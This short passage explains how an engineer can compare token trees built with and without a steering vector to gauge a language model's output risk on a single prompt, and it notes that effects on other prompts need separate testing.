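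For short outputs, an engineer can still build one token tree with the steering vector and one without it, then compare their risk intervals, as with a warning in the prompt. The steered tree's probabilities come from the complete steered network, so they reflect any side effects on the tokens in the tree. Like any token tree, it covers only one prompt, and the vector's effect on other prompts must be tested separately.
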